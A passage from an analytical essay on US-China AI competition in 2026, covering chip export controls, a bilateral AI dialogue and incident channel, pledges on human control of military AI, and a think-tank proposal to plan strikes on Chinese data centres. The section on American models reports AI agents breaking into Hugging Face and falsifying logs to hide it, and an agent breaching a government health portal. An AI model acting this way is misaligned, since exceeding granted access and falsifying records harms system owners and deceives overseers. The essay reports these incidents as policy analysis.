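DeepSeek's release cannot explain all of these decisions. Officials under President Biden had already considered restricting the H20, and those who later favoured selling it argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the list gives a fair picture of what Washington did after learning that a rival was closer than many people had thought. Officials tested the rival's product, argued about chips and tried to build faster. Any espionage or sabotage would probably be missing from the list, because Washington would have had good reason to keep it secret.

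This restraint is weak evidence about how Washington would respond to AGI. R1 approached the performance of an American product that customers could already buy, and DeepSeek published the model for anyone to download, so Americans could examine it within hours. The episode changed opinions about how far behind China was, but gave little reason to fear that China was about to gain a decisive advantage.

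American leaders also had grounds for confidence in their lead. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in written testimony in 2026 that export controls and limited capital left Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, on average about nine times as much per company as Alibaba would spend in a year. Chan wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, which implies that other things matter too.

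### China and the American models of 2026

In 2026 the more alarming advances came from American companies. In April Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called Anthropic's model Claude Mythos an inflection point for global security. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

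A Chinese official could reasonably have found these events frightening. If American agents broke into other people's systems by accident, the American government might be able to do much worse on purpose. But Beijing's most visible response was diplomacy. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance and asked for the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and stop treating so much technology as a security matter (VOV, *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, 2026, in Vietnamese).

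Neither man presented this as a reply to a particular American model, and China had other reasons to be friendly. It wanted to avoid new chip controls and preserve its trade truce with the United States. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks stopping further controls was very important to Beijing. The timing therefore fits a response to trade pressure at least as well as a response to dangerous American models.

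China was also reducing its dependence on American chips. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind. This effort is partly racing and partly hedging, since Chinese-made chips would help China compete and would protect it if Washington stopped sales altogether.

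China may be pursuing a different goal from the United States. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, and write that China is betting more on widespread use and on putting AI into physical systems. Like a fast follower, a government with that strategy has less reason to panic when a foreign laboratory pulls ahead. But the strategy would not remove the danger that the 2026 models posed, because a cyberattack could disrupt factories and power stations however well China had applied AI to them.

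China may have responded in secret as well, by strengthening its networks, spying on American laboratories or preparing to attack them.

### The dialogue on "super intelligence"

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the exchanges as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information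 the two sides would share.

On 8 October the Chinese Foreign Ministry declined to give a date for the next meeting, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A month later the two sides had fixed it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Whether the delegations met that day is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, when they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific countries, but a conversation between leaders is not the detailed exchange they had promised in September.

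In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He had earlier mentioned AI agents that escape control, and the danger that terrorists or criminals might acquire cyber or biological weapons.

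Specialists who spoke to VOA expect the incident channel to have a narrow purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such events, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She says that if either affected the control of nuclear weapons, the message should quickly reach both leaders.

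A working channel could prevent a bad mistake. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Chinese leaders might take the intrusion for the start of a war, much as some Soviet officers feared that Able Archer was a cover for one. A prompt, believable explanation from Washington could calm them. But a government that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to call the attack an accident, so the recipient would need a way to check the claim.

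The channel would do little to reduce the motive for preventive attack, because it would not show how close a rival was to AGI or how useful AGI would be in war. Comparing test methods might reveal a little more about both, depending on how much each side was willing to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that China was behind the United States but close enough to believe it could catch up. He thinks this makes cooperation harder and that the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve.

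### An unwritten promise about military AI

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made by AI. "No major military operation" should begin without a human involved, he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks to Trump is more general. In the passage quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

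President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's description covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define a major operation or specify what a person has to do to be involved. An officer who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy the wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

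Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. He had previously argued that regulation would help China win, so even a vague announcement was a change. But the guardrails would not stop a leader from deciding to attack a rival's programme, and neither would the promise about military AI, because a preventive attack ordered by a president involves a human from the start.

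### Chip controls in the same week

While preparing for the APEC summit in Shenzhen, the United States also tightened its limits on China's access to technology. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters would need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

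The United States had also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The agreement could be hedging, because it may protect American supplies in a crisis, but a country left outside can see it as denial of access.

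Trump's advisers disagreed about how tightly to restrict chip sales to China. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling, while Bessent wanted a harder line. Trump put off tougher limits, telling reporters that he did not want to insult China just before his visit. He said he would allow sales only of older chips and could accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own.

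Export controls may reassure American leaders, but they could also make Chinese leaders fear that their country will never catch up peacefully. Dialogue could ease some of that fear, but Chinese officials would have good reason to give signed American export rules more weight than unwritten American promises.

### A proposal to plan for strikes

The most explicit recent American discussion of using force is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. One of its nine recommendations is a rehearsal in which officials would work out when and how to act against a Chinese AGI programme.

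Stokes considers a situation in which the United States leads by several months, but China makes a surprise breakthrough that brings it close to AGI or gets it there first. In that case, he argues, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Some of these strikes could come before China had AGI, which would make them preventive. He also lists diplomacy, espionage and cyber operations. He wants government agencies to work out beforehand what intelligence they would need to justify such steps, and to weigh the risk of a general war.

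Critics objected to the whole idea. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". The AI-generated text of *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes criticism of the proposal as widespread. The entry's title leaves out Stokes's conditions.

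Leaders who decide in advance what evidence would justify an attack may find it harder to lower that standard when they are frightened or eager for war. Studying an attack carefully can also discourage it. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of possible raids on China's nuclear sites concluded that the raids would only delay the bomb and might bring retaliation. But plans give officials who favour an attack something ready to use, and a rival who learns of them may hide its laboratories or prepare to strike first.

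Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for strikes. He writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. He also accepts that AGI's arrival might be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case American officials might not know when the situation he describes had begun.

Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China builds it first. This plan would make the United States a fast follower, and strikes on the data centres would undermine it. But he notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets. His report also calls for diplomatic channels in which AGI is on the agenda.

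None of this is government policy. Stokes no longer holds office, and he asks officials only to examine an option. Trump and Bessent have publicly described a policy of staying ahead, restricting chips and talking to Beijing. But governments often draw on the work of think tanks, and Chinese officials cannot be sure that nobody in Washington is making such plans. A proposal can therefore increase their fear even if no American official adopts it.

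### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which had started the war.

These attacks are poor evidence that a country would use force to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Iran was already at war, and American and Israeli strikes had killed its head of state. It had little to lose by hitting American businesses in the Gulf, which were within reach of its weapons. It could have chosen these targets without believing they were close to producing AGI. The Modern War Institute at West Point explains that ordinary cloud centres also differ from those used to train the most advanced models, which need dense clusters of specialised chips. Damage to ordinary centres would not necessarily slow research at the training centres.

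The attacks also say little about whether one nuclear power would strike data centres on another's territory.

They did remove some doubt about whether a government at war would treat such buildings as fair targets, and analysts quickly drew lessons for defence. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, recommend spreading data centres over a wider area, treating them as critical infrastructure and preparing for more than cyberattacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) asks which AI systems should be in which countries, and under what conditions, before companies build sites they cannot easily move. This is the kind of hedging Frelinger and Mueller propose.

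The military also needs ordinary data centres. David Deptula, a retired American general quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that they will be essential for connecting aircraft, missile defences and drones. Even an enemy that thought AGI was a fantasy could therefore attack a data centre to weaken an army in the current war. The more armies depend on these sites, the harder it will be to tell a strike on a country's AI programme from a strike on its armed forces.

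Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. But he was arguing with American communities that did not want data centres, and he did not present the idea as protection from attack.

### What each capital says AI is worth

Trump made his clearest public statement about the stakes on 20 November 2026, when he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. His government uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, including systems that companies already sell, so he could have been talking about exports, cyberattacks or national prestige as easily as about AGI in war. If he meant AGI in war, he seemed to be expressing the belief in a first-mover advantage that went with more aggressive recommendations in RAND's exercise.

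Bessent argues that the United States must stay ahead in AI because its own laboratories are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He blamed those models for any AI-based attack that Americans see. The 2026 intrusions contradict this claim, since agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. His argument for a lead is defensive, and he did not predict that the leader could disarm its rival.

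On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. This suggests he expects large benefits from AI, but it does not show that he expects AGI, let alone that he expects it to decide a war.

Chinese officials publicly describe AI as both a shared benefit and a shared risk. Their statements on the dialogue in the autumn of 2026 gave no estimate of what AGI would be worth in war. The Foreign Ministry was careful even about the American term, saying it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), while Guo continued to speak of artificial intelligence. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley. Liao says the Chinese army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies,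 a goal that does not depend on AGI.

Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe. Chinese leaders who thought AGI would be decisive would have good reason to hide that belief from Washington, and Trump gains at home by describing a race that he says he is winning. A record of a private conversation shows that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable," but no comparable record about AGI is available from Beijing or Washington.

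Leaders' decisions about chip sales may reveal more about what they expect from AI. In November Trump suggested that the United States could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A president convinced that AGI was close, and that whichever country built it first would dominate the other, would hardly plan to supply his rival that soon. He seems to expect the competition to last for years and China to still be a customer.
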